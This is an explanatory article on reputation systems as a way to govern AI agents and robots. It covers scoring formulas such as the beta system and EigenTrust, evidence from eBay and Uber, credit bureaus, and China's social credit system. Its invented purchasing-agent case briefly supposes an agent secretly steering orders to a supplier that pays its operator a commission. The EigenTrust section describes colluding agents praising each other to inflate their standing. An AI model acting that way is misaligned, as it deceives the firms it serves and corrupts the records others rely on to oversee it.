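# Reputation systems for governing AI agents and robots

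## What reputation systems are and why they are proposed for AI agents and robots

A reputation system collects and combines reports of how people, firms or machines have behaved, and shows the resulting record to others who must decide how to deal with them. The best-known ones run on online marketplaces such as eBay, where buyers rate sellers, and Uber, where passengers rate drivers. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) traces the idea to the medieval Champagne fairs, where merchants also had to trade with strangers.

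Researchers and companies now propose such systems for AI agents and robots. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or payments. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gains from its work. Agents already book travel, negotiate contracts and manage investments, and more and more of them deal with people and other agents unconnected to their operator. Someone who deals with a stranger's agent cannot see which model it runs on or what instructions it has, and may not know who operates it.

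The first of two invented cases is a purchasing agent that buys parts for small engineering firms. A firm with nine employees gives it a list of bearings and bolts, a deadline and a budget. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates, places the order and pays from an account that the firm has funded. The firm did not build the agent and cannot inspect it or tell whether it is steering orders to a supplier that pays the agent's operator a commission. The suppliers worry that the agent will cancel after they have cut the steel.

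The second case is a delivery robot that carries groceries along the pavement. The parties most exposed to its bad conduct did not hire it. They are pedestrians, wheelchair users who find a kerb ramp blocked, and the city that has to decide whether to allow the robot on its streets.

### The reputation loop

Suppose the purchasing agent orders bolts of a lower grade than the firm specified, and a machine breaks. The order is the conduct, and the firm becomes a rater by reporting it. The score-keeper is the body or software that collects ratings and publishes the results. It files the report under the agent's identifier, which is the name, key or account the record belongs to. It then recalculates the agent's score, a number or grade that summarises its reputation. Scoring formulas differ considerably between systems.

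A second firm then looks the agent up and either hires a competitor or hires this agent but caps the order at £200. Either way, the operator earns less, so it responds, perhaps by rewriting the agent's instructions so that the agent checks grades before paying, and the next order comes out right. The process is similar for the robot. A pedestrian reports the blocked ramp, the fleet's score drops, the city removes a few streets from the fleet's permit, and the operator changes the routes.

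A taxi driver with a bad reputation loses work and can respond by changing how they drive. When an AI agent gets a bad reputation, its operator loses money, but the agent's behavior depends on its configuration, which includes its model, instructions, tools and memory. The loss improves the agent's behavior only if someone changes that configuration in response.

A single score can also hide how much evidence it is based on. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, therefore separates two quantities. F is how good the reports are, and M is how long and well established the record is. The agent receives a volume of business v(F, M), which increases with both. Ten perfect orders and a thousand perfect orders give the same F, but the longer record should attract more work.

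The loop also needs enough people to see the record. Hu and colleagues cite a condition that Nowak and Sigmund derived for favours among strangers. Cooperation lasts only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If the recipient gains four times what the helper gives up, people must know each other's reputation in more than a quarter of encounters. Commercial orders are not favours, so that exact threshold does not apply to them, but it is still true that the more a party gives up by acting honestly, relative to the benefit, the more widely the record has to circulate.

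### Informing and deterring

A reputation system serves two purposes, selection and sanction. In selection, ratings inform the next party, who can then pick a better agent. A sanction is a penalty on the rated party for bad conduct, such as lost work or access, and the prospect of one may deter misconduct. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, observe that the same rating mechanism can serve either purpose.

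Selection and deterrence address different problems. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* distinguishes hidden quality from hidden action. An Airbnb host who knowingly rents out a defective flat has hidden its quality. Hidden action, which economists call moral hazard, concerns what a party does or fails to do when nobody is watching. A robot with a poor obstacle sensor is a case of hidden quality. Deterrence doesn't work here because no threat will improve the sensor, but selection still does, because a bad record can keep the robot off a crowded street.

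There is good evidence from eBay that ratings can make people behave better, at least when improving is easy. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could retaliate against a bad rating by giving the buyer one, and many buyers kept quiet for fear of this. eBay then restricted sellers to positive ratings or none. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) followed about 15,000 users over three years and measured the effect using separate, anonymous star ratings whose rules had not changed. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers did not leave at a higher rate. Because the study tracked the same sellers before and after the change, the gain came from sellers who stayed and behaved better. An eBay seller can improve by describing items honestly and shipping them sooner, but the operator of an AI agent may have no such easy remedy, or may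 find it easier to start again under another name.

Gatta and colleagues describe the operator's choice as a comparison between what it can gain immediately by cheating and what it would lose. The loss is the future earnings its record would have brought, minus what it could still earn after a fresh start, plus the direct cost of getting back into business and any penalty. Cheating is deterred as long as the loss is larger than the gain. A good record increases the loss by raising future earnings, but it also increases the gain, because customers entrust larger sums to the agent.

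Most proposals for AI agents use reputation both to select agents and to keep them reliable. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), scores filter the candidates for a task, and the threat of lost earnings is meant to keep agents reliable afterwards. It also proposes graduated authority, under which agents with poor records face spending caps and compulsory oversight while those with good records work with little interference. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes making reputation a "first-class control mechanism" for software agents, which goes well beyond using ratings to help people choose.

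### Trust, credentials, licences, tests and liability

Reputation gets confused with several related concepts, including trust, which is one party's willingness to rely on another for a particular task. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, illustrates the difference with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation." A firm that has used the purchasing agent for two years without a wrong order may keep using it regardless of its reputation score. Trust also depends on the alternatives. In Jøsang's example, a person would refuse to use a frayed rope in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, even though they think it is equally likely to snap in both cases.

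A credential is a checkable statement by a third party about an agent or its operator, such as a signed certificate that a particular registered company owns the purchasing agent. It can be valid before the agent has done any work, and it need not cover conduct. A licence is permission from an authority to do something otherwise forbidden, such as the city's permit for the robot. A pre-deployment test measures performance under chosen conditions before release, for example by requiring the robot to stop within half a metre when a dummy moves in front of it. Reputation is based on reports of conduct after release, under uncontrolled conditions, from whoever happens to be there.

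Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. If a robot knocks someone down and breaks their wrist, a court can order the operator to pay the victim, whereas a lower reputation score does not compensate the victim. Both liability and reputation can still give operators a reason to prevent harm. In *Cooperation Without Enforcement*, Bakos and Dellarocas compare online reputation with litigation as ways of assuring quality, and ask whether reputation might be more efficient.

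Reputation systems can also address misconduct that no rule or law prohibits. Jøsang contrasts "hard" security, such as passwords and access controls, with "soft" security, in which a community enforces its own norms. Hard security enforces explicit rules about who may do what. A service that misleads its customers may break none of these rules, and perhaps no law where it is based, but its customers can still report it. AI agents will behave badly in ways that no rule-writer foresaw, and this is probably the best reason for recording their conduct.

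### Where the idea came from

Work on reputation among artificial agents predates language models by decades. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, simulated a small society of agents that search for food. Eating takes time, during which a neighbour can attack and take the food. Half the agents follow a norm against attacking anyone who is eating their own food, while the other half, the cheaters, attack anyone weaker than themselves. Only the norm-followers give up chances to take food, though the norm also protects the cheaters.

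The researchers then let each norm-follower remember which cheaters had attacked it and stop respecting their property. In a further version, norm-followers also shared these names. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, rebuilt the model with simulated agents acting one at a time instead of all at once. The table gives each side's strength (energy) at the end of the runs. The first row of the original figures comes from an earlier study by Conte and Castelfranchi.

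| What norm-followers know | Original: norm-followers | Original: cheaters | Replication: norm-followers | Replication: cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 2,634 | 5,897 | 2,800 | 5,384 |
| Own experience only | 3,764 | 5,973 | 2,870 | 5,329 |
| Own experience and gossip | 4,734 | 4,968 | 3,880 | 4,317 |

Private memory helped in the original experiment but hardly at all in the replication. Shared records helped in both, though the cheaters still finished ahead each time. The cheaters never reformed because the program fixed each agent's strategy at the start. The experiment therefore shows that reputation can sanction cheaters by shifting the burden of good behaviour onto them, but it cannot show whether reputation deters cheating. It also leaves out much else, such as agents lying about each other or changing their names.

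Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher, applied the idea to public policy in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), a chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency*. He wanted regulators to define the outcome they want, measure it in real time, let algorithms adjust the rules as data arrive, and check periodically that the algorithms still work. Taxis were his main example. Uber asked every passenger to rate the driver and dropped drivers with poor ratings. He thought this protected customers better than any amount of government regulation. He wrote that in services using unlicensed private cars, "reputation entirely replaces regulation, seemingly with no ill effect", but he offered no figures. He acknowledged risks, chiefly to privacy and from "mission creep", the reuse of data for purposes other than the original one. He asked for strict limits on such reuse and for data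 that outsiders can audit.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo worked out what the proposal would require. They describe it as a control system, like a thermostat. It measures a person's behaviour, compares it with a target, and applies rewards or penalties to close the gap. The first problem is that the measurement nearly always captures a stand-in for the real goal. University rankings, for example, were meant to make universities accountable, but universities responded by hiring "ranking managers". Whoever sets the formula also gains power over everyone in the database. And as more people join, staying out becomes harder, until joining is voluntary only in name. Their comparisons range from Uber to China's social credit system. Evgeny Morozov, in an essay excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*, objected that O'Reilly's approach shifts regulation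 away from corporate misconduct and towards the constant electronic guidance of individuals.

These critics were writing about people, and some of their concerns, such as the loss of personal autonomy, are weaker when the scored party is software. The measure can still drift, and the score-keeper is still powerful. Morozov's objection may even be stronger for software, because a regulator focused on scoring the purchasing agent could overlook the company that runs it.

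### The argument in five premises

Proponents of governing by reputation argue that AI agents and robots will behave acceptably if a shared record of their conduct is used to decide what work, money and access they get. This argument depends on five premises.

1. The record stays attached to what earned it.
2. Reports reflect conduct.
3. Losing reputation changes conduct.
4. Honest newcomers can get in.
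5. Someone answers for harm and for errors in the score.

The loop depends on the first three premises. Hu and colleagues list eight preconditions for it: persistent identity, behavioural continuity, repeated interaction, memory, observability, sensitivity to sanctions, costly identity and social learning. Most of these fit under those three premises. If the operator replaces the purchasing agent's model overnight, its record of nine hundred good orders describes software that no longer runs. If a supplier can buy praise, or a rival can plant complaints, the score reflects spending rather than conduct. And if nobody who controls the agent cares about the loss, bad conduct continues until no customers are left.

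The fourth premise is needed because a system can keep order by excluding all newcomers. It is also in tension with the first. Where new names are free, a market must either penalize every newcomer for the misconduct of those who returned under a clean name or let the cheats back in. The fifth matters because a score does not compensate victims or correct its own mistakes. Hu and colleagues warn of "blame displacement", in which accountability moves from operators, whom a regulator could reach, to a score for which nobody is responsible.

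Selection alone does not need all of these premises in full. It does not need the third, because a city can keep a badly rated robot off its streets even if the rating changes nothing about the robot. The fourth can partly fail, because a firm choosing among established agents still chooses better with a record than without one, though it may miss a better newcomer and pay more. Selection also does not need the part of the fifth premise about compensation, but it does need the part about errors, because an uncorrected error misleads whoever chooses next.

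It needs the second premise in full and the first in a particular form. For selection, the record must follow the configuration, because that is what will act next time. For deterrence, it must follow the operator, who feels the loss and can respond to it. An identifier must therefore track both to support both uses. Hu and colleagues think reputation supports neither use for present-day agents and call it "structurally inapplicable" to them. They argue against deterrence largely on the grounds that the agent itself cannot learn from punishment, but this matters less where an identifiable operator bears the loss. They argue against selection on the grounds that configurations change silently under a constant name, a problem that an operator's good intentions do not solve.

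## How credit bureaus and online platforms turn conduct into a score

Credit bureaus tracked borrowers' reputations long before online marketplaces existed. In *The Chinese Social Credit System*, Mac Síthigh and Siems trace credit reporting in the United States from the nineteenth century to the 1960s, when lenders began using computers and statistics to predict who would repay.

### Consumer credit scores

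A modern credit score estimates how likely a person is to fall seriously behind on a debt. In the United States the raters are mostly lenders. Banks, card issuers and car-finance companies send account data to the credit bureaus, usually once a month, and the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep a file on each borrower. The file shows when the person opened each account, the credit limit, the amount owed, and whether payments arrived on time or 30, 60 or 90 days late. It also lists bankruptcies, debts in collection and recent applications for credit, but it doesn't include anyone's opinion of the borrower.

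A scoring company such as FICO then takes a large sample of credit files from, say, two years ago, marks everyone who later fell 90 days behind, and fits a formula that separates those people from the rest. Late payments count most, followed by how much the person owes, especially relative to their credit limits.

The formula yields odds, which the company converts to a convenient scale. Suppose a score of 600 means 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and every extra 20 points doubles the odds. (These figures are invented, but scorecard designers commonly use a scale of this type.) Then 620 means 60 to 1 and 640 means 120 to 1. A lender that earns £40 on a good loan and loses £1,000 on a bad one breaks even at 25 to 1, so it would turn away applicants who score below about 595, or charge them more.

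Lenders report whether borrowers pay on time, which is also what a credit score predicts. A lender can normally tell from its own records whether a payment was late. Few of the things people want to know about an AI agent are as easy to record.

### Ratings on eBay and Uber

Mac Síthigh and Siems point out that credit agencies gather their data centrally, while online platforms base their scores on the opinions their users submit.

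*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes how eBay's system worked in its early years. After an auction, the buyer and the seller could each give the other +1, 0 or −1, with a one-line comment. A user's score was the number of different people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one, so repeated praise from one friend counted only once. But the score mixed up quality and volume. A seller with 1,000 positives and no negatives had the same score as one with 1,250 positives and 250 negatives. In 2003 eBay started to show the percentage of positive ratings as well. About half of buyers left feedback, and sellers received a negative only 1% of the time.

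Uber penalizes drivers whose average rating falls too low. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, studied Uber drivers in Chicago in early 2017. Passengers could give the driver one to five stars after each trip, and did so on 29.8% of trips. Uber averaged the ratings from the driver's last 500 trips and showed the result to the driver and to each new passenger. It warned the driver when the average came close to a threshold, and stopped sending the driver trips if the average then fell below it.

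Every rating counts toward a driver's average, but each has little effect when there are 500 of them. If a one-star trip replaces a five-star trip, the average falls by 4/500, or 0.008, so it takes 25 such trips to bring a driver down from 4.8 to 4.6. The median, or middle rating, would stay at exactly five for nearly every driver because most trips get five stars, so Uber could not use it to tell drivers apart.

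A few malicious ratings can't shift the median, but for the same reason it hides rare disasters. A delivery robot with 99 uneventful trips and one collision has the same median as a robot with 100 uneventful trips. The collision changes the mean, but a few dozen more uneventful trips will dilute its effect. The score-keeper should probably publish a separate count of rare, serious harms and leave them out of any average.

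### The beta reputation system

Neither eBay's count nor Uber's mean shows how much evidence there is behind good conduct. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that takes the amount of evidence into account. If an agent has r good outcomes and s bad ones, its score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This score is the expected value of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of good conduct is, from 0 to 1. Before any reports come in, the curve is flat, which has the same effect on the score as giving every agent one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. Each report shifts the curve, and it narrows as reports accumulate.

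Suppose one purchasing agent has delivered 9 good orders and 1 bad one, so its score is 10/12, or 0.83. Another has delivered 900 good orders and 100 bad ones and scores 901/1,002, or 0.90. A newcomer with no orders scores 1/2. The two experienced agents have the same 90% success rate, but the formula pulls the score of the agent with fewer orders closer to 0.5. The width of the curve shows the difference more clearly, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for the agent with ten orders and 0.01 for the agent with a thousand. A firm about to place a large order would therefore benefit from knowing the width as well as the score.

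A report can be part good and part bad. For example, a firm that received the right bolts a week late could report half a good outcome and half a bad one. The score-keeper can also give each report a weight that depends on the value of the order. Otherwise, an agent could make up for one bad £20,000 order with a few dozen good £5 orders.

An agent starts with a score of 0.5 and falls below that once it has more bad outcomes than good ones. It could then raise its score by taking a new name. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can change identity.

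### Forgetting old ratings

Old reports mislead if an agent's behaviour has changed. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. Each time a new report arrives, the score-keeper multiplies the existing totals of good and bad outcomes by λ and then adds the new report. With λ = 0.9, the latest report counts in full, the one before it counts 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. With λ = 1, every report counts equally, however old it is.

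In one of their examples, a party receives 25 good reports in a row and then 25 bad ones. The table shows its score, from 0 to 1, at three points in this sequence.

| Reports so far | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 good | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 25 good, then 5 bad | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 25 good, then 25 bad | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

With no forgetting, five bad orders in a row still leave the agent at 0.81, which many firms would accept. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, the same orders lower the score to 0.56, and firms are likely to notice the drop.

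Faster forgetting also lowers the highest score an agent can reach. With λ = 0.9, the total of good outcomes can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so the score can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. An agent with forty perfect orders then has almost the same score as one with four thousand. Because the extra years of honest work barely raise the older agent's score, its operator has less to lose by cheating.

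Other systems discard old records more abruptly. Uber stops counting a trip after 500 newer ones, and United States law requires credit bureaus to delete most late payments after seven years.

Hu and colleagues criticise the beta system for assuming that behaviour never changes. That is true of the basic formula, but the forgetting factor is meant to account for changes in behaviour. It works best when the change is gradual. After a sudden change, such as a switch to a new model, the score reflects the difference only after several customers have received the wrong bolts.

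### Weighting raters by their own standing

So far every rater has counted equally. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving less weight to raters who have a poor or short record themselves. In their formula, a good report counts almost in full if the rater has 1,000 good outcomes and no bad ones. Its weight is 0.5 if the rater has three good outcomes and no bad ones, 0.29 if the rater has three of each, and zero if the rater has no record.

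A rater's standing depends on other raters, whose standing depends on others in turn. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), therefore calculates everyone's standing together. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where users' computers, called peers, download files directly from one another and some peers pass off fake files as real.

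Each party first scores every other party by subtracting the number of bad dealings they have had from the number of good ones, and sets any negative score to zero. It then divides each score by the total, so that its scores add up to one. This prevents a cheat from awarding an accomplice a million points. Because negative scores become zero, a party with a terrible record gets the same score as a stranger.

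Suppose three parties, A, B and C, deal with one another. A has had eight good dealings with B and two with C, so it gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. B has had five with each of the others and gives 0.5 to each. C has had good dealings only with A, which gets all of C's trust. If all three raters count equally, the standings are:

- A: (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.50
- B: 0.8 / 3 = 0.27
- C: (0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.23

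EigenTrust now repeats the calculation, weighting each rater by the standing it has just received, until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 0.42 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.25 for C. B's standing rises because its praise comes from A, which has the highest standing, and A's falls because the rater that scores it highest is C, which has the lowest. The final list is the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values, which gives EigenTrust its name.

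Cheats can still keep their standing by praising each other. Suppose one operator runs B and C, which give all their trust to each other, and A trusts neither. If all three start with equal shares, B and C will keep two thirds of the standing forever. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues designate some peers as pre-trusted, such as the network's designers, and transfer a fixed fraction of everyone's standing to them each round. If A is pre-trusted and the fraction is a fifth, B and C lose a fifth of their standing every round until they have practically none.

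The protection depends on whom the pre-trusted parties trust. If B serves A honestly and A has no other partner, A gives all its trust to B, and the pair ends up with 80% of the standing. Someone also has to choose the pre-trusted parties, and Kamvar and colleagues leave the method open. The designers were a natural choice for a file-sharing network. In a market where AI agents from competing companies trade, whoever picks the pre-trusted parties strongly influences who gets work.

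In the researchers' simulations of EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fakes even when cheats acting independently made up as much as 70% of the network. Some of these fakes came from honest peers, which passed on a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. This result assumes the network computes the scores correctly. In the secure version, several peers compute each score and take a majority vote, but a coordinated group with more than 40% of the peers could corrupt the scores.

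The simulations also revealed a problem unrelated to cheating. When every peer downloaded from the source with the highest score, one peer ended up with almost all the traffic it could handle, and it was a different peer in each run. A peer with an early lead got more downloads, which earned it more good ratings. The researchers fixed this by having peers choose sources at random in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance of trying one with a score of zero. Newcomers start at zero, so without that 10% they might never be chosen.

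### Measured effects on prices, sales and conduct

Sellers with good records may also write better listings and stock better goods, so it is hard to tell what the record itself is worth. Resnick and colleagues solved this with an experiment. One of them, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He paired similar lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his usual name and the other to one of seven new names he had created. He provided the same service under every name.

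Across 198 pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56% of theirs. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 19%.

This premium is small compared with what a dishonest seller could gain. On a lot worth $15, it is about $1.20. A seller who takes the $15 and sends nothing would have to make thirteen more sales at a newcomer's discount to lose as much, counting only the lower prices. That should discourage a dealer who sells dozens of lots a week, but would hardly discourage someone who is about to leave eBay.

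The researchers then bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods were not as described. Over 35 further pairs, these complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect. Buyers had reason to care about such complaints, because in earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record later got a neutral or negative rating in 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.50% for similar sellers who already had one. But buyers may never have seen the complaints, because the listing page showed only the net score and they had to click to read more.

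Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger reaction to negative ratings. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5% on average before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. Over ten weeks at those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would grow to 163 before a negative rating, or fall to 43 after one. Later negatives did much less damage, but they arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negatives than their lifetime average.

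The cause of the drop is less certain than its size. Buyers may have stayed away, or sellers who were losing interest may have listed fewer items and served customers worse. Later negative ratings arrived faster, which fits sellers who stop trying once their record is no longer clean. How the platform displays ratings also matters. Resnick and colleagues note that an earlier version of the same research found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to show it.

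A study of purchased Amazon reviews, cited in *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), found that ratings can affect sales even when they are false. A change in sales therefore shows that buyers believe a score, but it doesn't prove that the score is accurate or that it improves anyone's conduct.

The best evidence on conduct comes from Uber, because drivers' phones recorded how they drove, independently of what passengers thought. *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, by Athey and colleagues, covers about 6.9 million trips (Savchuk 2025, *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance*). Passengers gave higher ratings to drivers who kept a steady speed, braked gently and left their phones alone. Drivers warned about low ratings then handled their phones less and accelerated less, and the improvement lasted after Uber told them they were no longer at risk. The drivers Uber removed had been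 measurably worse than average.

Uber did not send the warnings at random, so some of the improvement may just be recovery from a bad spell. In a randomised experiment in the same study, drivers who got a detailed dashboard of their own driving improved more than the control group, and the worst drivers improved most. But the dashboard gave drivers information and carried no new threat. Even the first warning, which arrived when a driver was still far from removal, had a strong effect. Many drivers may not have known that they braked harder than others. The study is therefore better evidence for feedback than for sanctions.

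The 2019 draft found that Uber drivers drove 0.16 standard deviations better than licensed taxi drivers working through the same app, but the published version describes the two groups as comparable.

*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) analysed 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards, whose value depends on their condition. Sellers can grade a card themselves for free or pay an independent company to grade it. Among self-graded cards, a one-point rise in the researchers' index of seller reputation went with a price about 8% higher relative to the market. Among independently graded cards, it went with a price about 7% lower, which the researchers cannot readily explain. The data are observational, but they fit the idea that buyers rely on a seller's record when they lack better evidence.

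Their model explains why a record can back a claim only up to a certain value. Let V be the value of a card in top condition, and suppose a poor card is worth nothing. A seller who makes no claim gets π₀V, where π₀ is the share of cards that buyers expect to be good. A seller who falsely claims top condition gets V but then loses φρ, where ρ is the seller's reputation and φ is how much a lie costs per unit of reputation. Honesty pays as long as V − φρ is less than π₀V, which means

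V < φρ / (1 − π₀)

With the model's illustrative values, π₀ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, a seller with a perfect reputation of 1 can credibly vouch for cards worth up to 0.71, and a seller with a reputation of 0.5 for cards up to 0.36. For more expensive cards, sellers do better to pay for a certificate. The data fit this pattern, as sellers with better reputations switched to certificates at higher prices. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent's record could support orders up to a certain size, and the firm should ask for a certificate or a deposit for anything larger.

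### What these systems rely on

Credit bureaus file a borrower's history under a legal name, a date of birth and usually a government number, so someone who defaults can't start over with a clean file. Uber checks a driver's licence, insurance and criminal record before the first trip, which makes it hard for a removed driver to return. In the period Resnick and colleagues studied, eBay let users register again without their earlier reputation. An AI agent may have only an account or a cryptographic key, which its operator can replace in seconds.

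A borrower who misses a loan payment has also broken a contract, so the lender can sue and may be able to repossess the car. The credit score adds to that pressure but does not replace it. Jøsang and Ismail present reputation as a substitute for the law where it is unclear which country's courts apply, or where suing would cost more than the deal is worth. Many of the purchasing agent's orders will be like this, such as £60 of bolts from a supplier in one country through an operator in another. Reputation then has to work without the courts that support it in consumer lending.

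eBay and Uber can also expel people, because they own the marketplace. An agent that trades across many websites has no single gatekeeper, and a ban from one site leaves the others open. File-sharing networks had the same difficulty, and EigenTrust's answer was to make bad peers less likely to be chosen.

Finally, each of these scores covers a narrow kind of conduct. A credit score predicts repayment, and an Uber rating covers car journeys. The agent that buys bolts today may negotiate a lease tomorrow under the same name, and nine hundred good orders are weak evidence of its skill with leases. A score-keeper could rate each type of task separately, but that would split one long record into many short ones, and under the beta formula the agent would start at 0.5 in each new type of work.

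## China's social credit system: what was built and what it did

China's social credit system extends the idea of a credit file from repaying debts to obeying the law and keeping contracts. The government does not give every citizen a single score that decides who may fly, borrow or rent a flat, though Western news reports often say it does. The German research institute MERICS, in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, found that the original plan did not include a score for everyone. In 2019 Mac Síthigh and Siems still thought one might come, but Table.Media reported in *Social Credit System* (2025) that the government's 2025 guidelines did not include one.

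The system is a loose collection of databases, lists, penalties and rewards. MERICS counted 47 institutions involved in it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is China's economic planning agency, and the People's Bank of China, the central bank, lead the work.

### The parts of the system

The oldest part of the social credit system is financial credit reporting. In the early 1990s, officials wanted banks to lend to villagers and small firms that had no documented financial history. The central bank's Credit Reference Centre now collects repayment data and gives lenders a report on each borrower. These reports contained no score when Mac Síthigh and Siems described them in 2019. Private companies run separate scores, such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit.

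The government widened the aim after a series of frauds and food-safety scandals. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the larger system in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). According to Kuo's *Social Credit System in China* (2024), its targets included counterfeit goods, tax evasion, benefit fraud and academic misconduct. Kuo found no national definition of "social credit", but twenty provinces had adopted Shanghai's 2017 definition, which is how far a person or organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. The city of Chaoyang used nearly the same wording in its *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulation* (2026).

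A second part is a set of files on legal compliance. Every resident has a permanent 18-digit identity number, and the government gave every company and organisation an 18-digit code to replace the separate codes that different agencies had used. Agencies file records of licences, fines, court judgments and unpaid taxes under these numbers. By October 2022, the platform that connects the agencies held more than 10 billion entries.

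The files are less well connected than that figure suggests. MERICS found that various agencies shared only 10 to 25% of their blacklist records with the central databases. One foreign company had a serious offence recorded on one platform but missing from another that should have shown it. Most of the work still depends on officials who investigate, write reports and make decisions, and MERICS considers the system the least digitised of China's monitoring projects.

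Courts and agencies also publish blacklists of serious offenders and "red lists" of people and firms with good records. The *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (NDRC and People's Bank of China, 2025) names about 40 blacklists, covering matters such as unpaid wages for migrant workers, tax offences, evasion of military service and fraud in public housing.

Blacklisting can lead to joint sanctions, in which several agencies penalize the blacklisted party. The official slogan is "dishonest in one area, facing restrictions everywhere". Agencies arranged these sanctions through agreements with one another, including 51 at national level. Kuo reports no new agreements since 2019. When a company is blacklisted for serious misconduct, agencies can also penalize its legal representative and whoever was directly responsible.

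The points schemes that made the system famous are local. At least 21 cities had one by May 2019.

### From an unpaid judgment to the defaulter list, and off it

The courts' list of judgment defaulters is the most developed of the blacklists. Suppose a furniture maker owes a timber merchant ¥200,000, loses in court and still doesn't pay. The merchant asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court orders the furniture maker to pay and warns her that she may go on the list.

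The Supreme People's Court requires courts to list debtors who are able to pay and refuse, so the court has to judge whether the furniture maker can pay. If it decides that she can, it uploads her name, gender, age and identity number to a public database. Kuo describes courts that also showed debtors' photographs on buses and station screens or made short videos about them. Others arranged for telephone companies to replace the ringing tone callers hear with a message asking them to urge the debtor to pay.

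The listing also bars her from buying plane tickets, the better train seats, property or holidays, and from sending her children to private school. Travel bans are easy to enforce because passengers need an identity number to book. The Supreme People's Court signed an agreement with 44 other agencies, which can apply sanctions of their own.

If she pays in full, the court must remove her within three working days under the Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules. The merchant can also ask for her removal, which gives them both a reason to settle. If she never pays, she can stay on the list indefinitely. If she thinks the listing is a mistake, she must first ask the court that listed her to correct it. She can then go to the next court up, but the restrictions stay in force while it decides.

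The furniture maker can clear her listing with one payment of an amount she knows, whereas an eBay seller or Uber driver can repair a rating only by adding many good transactions to the average. This makes the list well suited to collecting a debt. It would be harder to use for conduct that nobody can undo, such as a robot injuring a pedestrian.

### Rongcheng's points scheme

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, declared 2012 its "Year of Credit Construction" and launched its scheme after about two years of preparation. According to Kuo, it covered 601,000 local residents, 30,000 migrants, 16,000 companies, and 140 party and government departments.

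Everyone started with 1,000 points. The city listed 570 kinds of conduct for which individuals would lose points and 150 for which they would earn them. It then sorted people into grades.

| Grade (2016 rules) | Points | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1,050 or more | Largest rewards |
| AA | 1,030–1,049 | Smaller rewards |
| A | 960–1,029 | Starting grade |
| B | 850–959 | Warnings, interviews, closer supervision |
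| C | 600–849 | Loss of subsidies and honours, limits on loans, public contracts and jobs |
| D | Below 600 | As for C |

A resident could therefore reach AA with a net gain of 30 points and fall to B with a net loss of 41. Drunk driving sent a person straight to B, and being put on the courts' defaulter list sent them to D, however many points they had earned.

As a reward, residents graded AAA travelled free on public transport, and those graded AA paid half. Both groups could borrow up to ¥300,000 without a guarantor at a reduced interest rate. Hospitals waived deposits on bills below ¥50,000 for AAA residents and below ¥20,000 for AA residents. In 2019 the city raised the points for volunteering, charitable gifts and blood donation to encourage more of each.

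By then the central government was restricting such schemes. The NDRC had announced by July 2019 that cities could use personal scores to give rewards but not to punish people or restrict their access to basic public services. In 2021 Rongcheng rewrote its rules to ban joint punishment based on personal scores, let residents opt out of having a score, and cut the list of conduct that lost them points from 570 items to 70. Residents no longer earned points for donating blood, and they lost points for an overdue loan only if a court or agency had confirmed the debt and they still refused to pay.

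In practice, withholding a reward was hard to distinguish from punishing someone. In 2022 and 2023, Rongcheng advertised jobs for teachers and community workers that required a grade of at least B. A resident graded C who can't apply for a teaching post will probably see that as a penalty, even if it isn't one under the rules.

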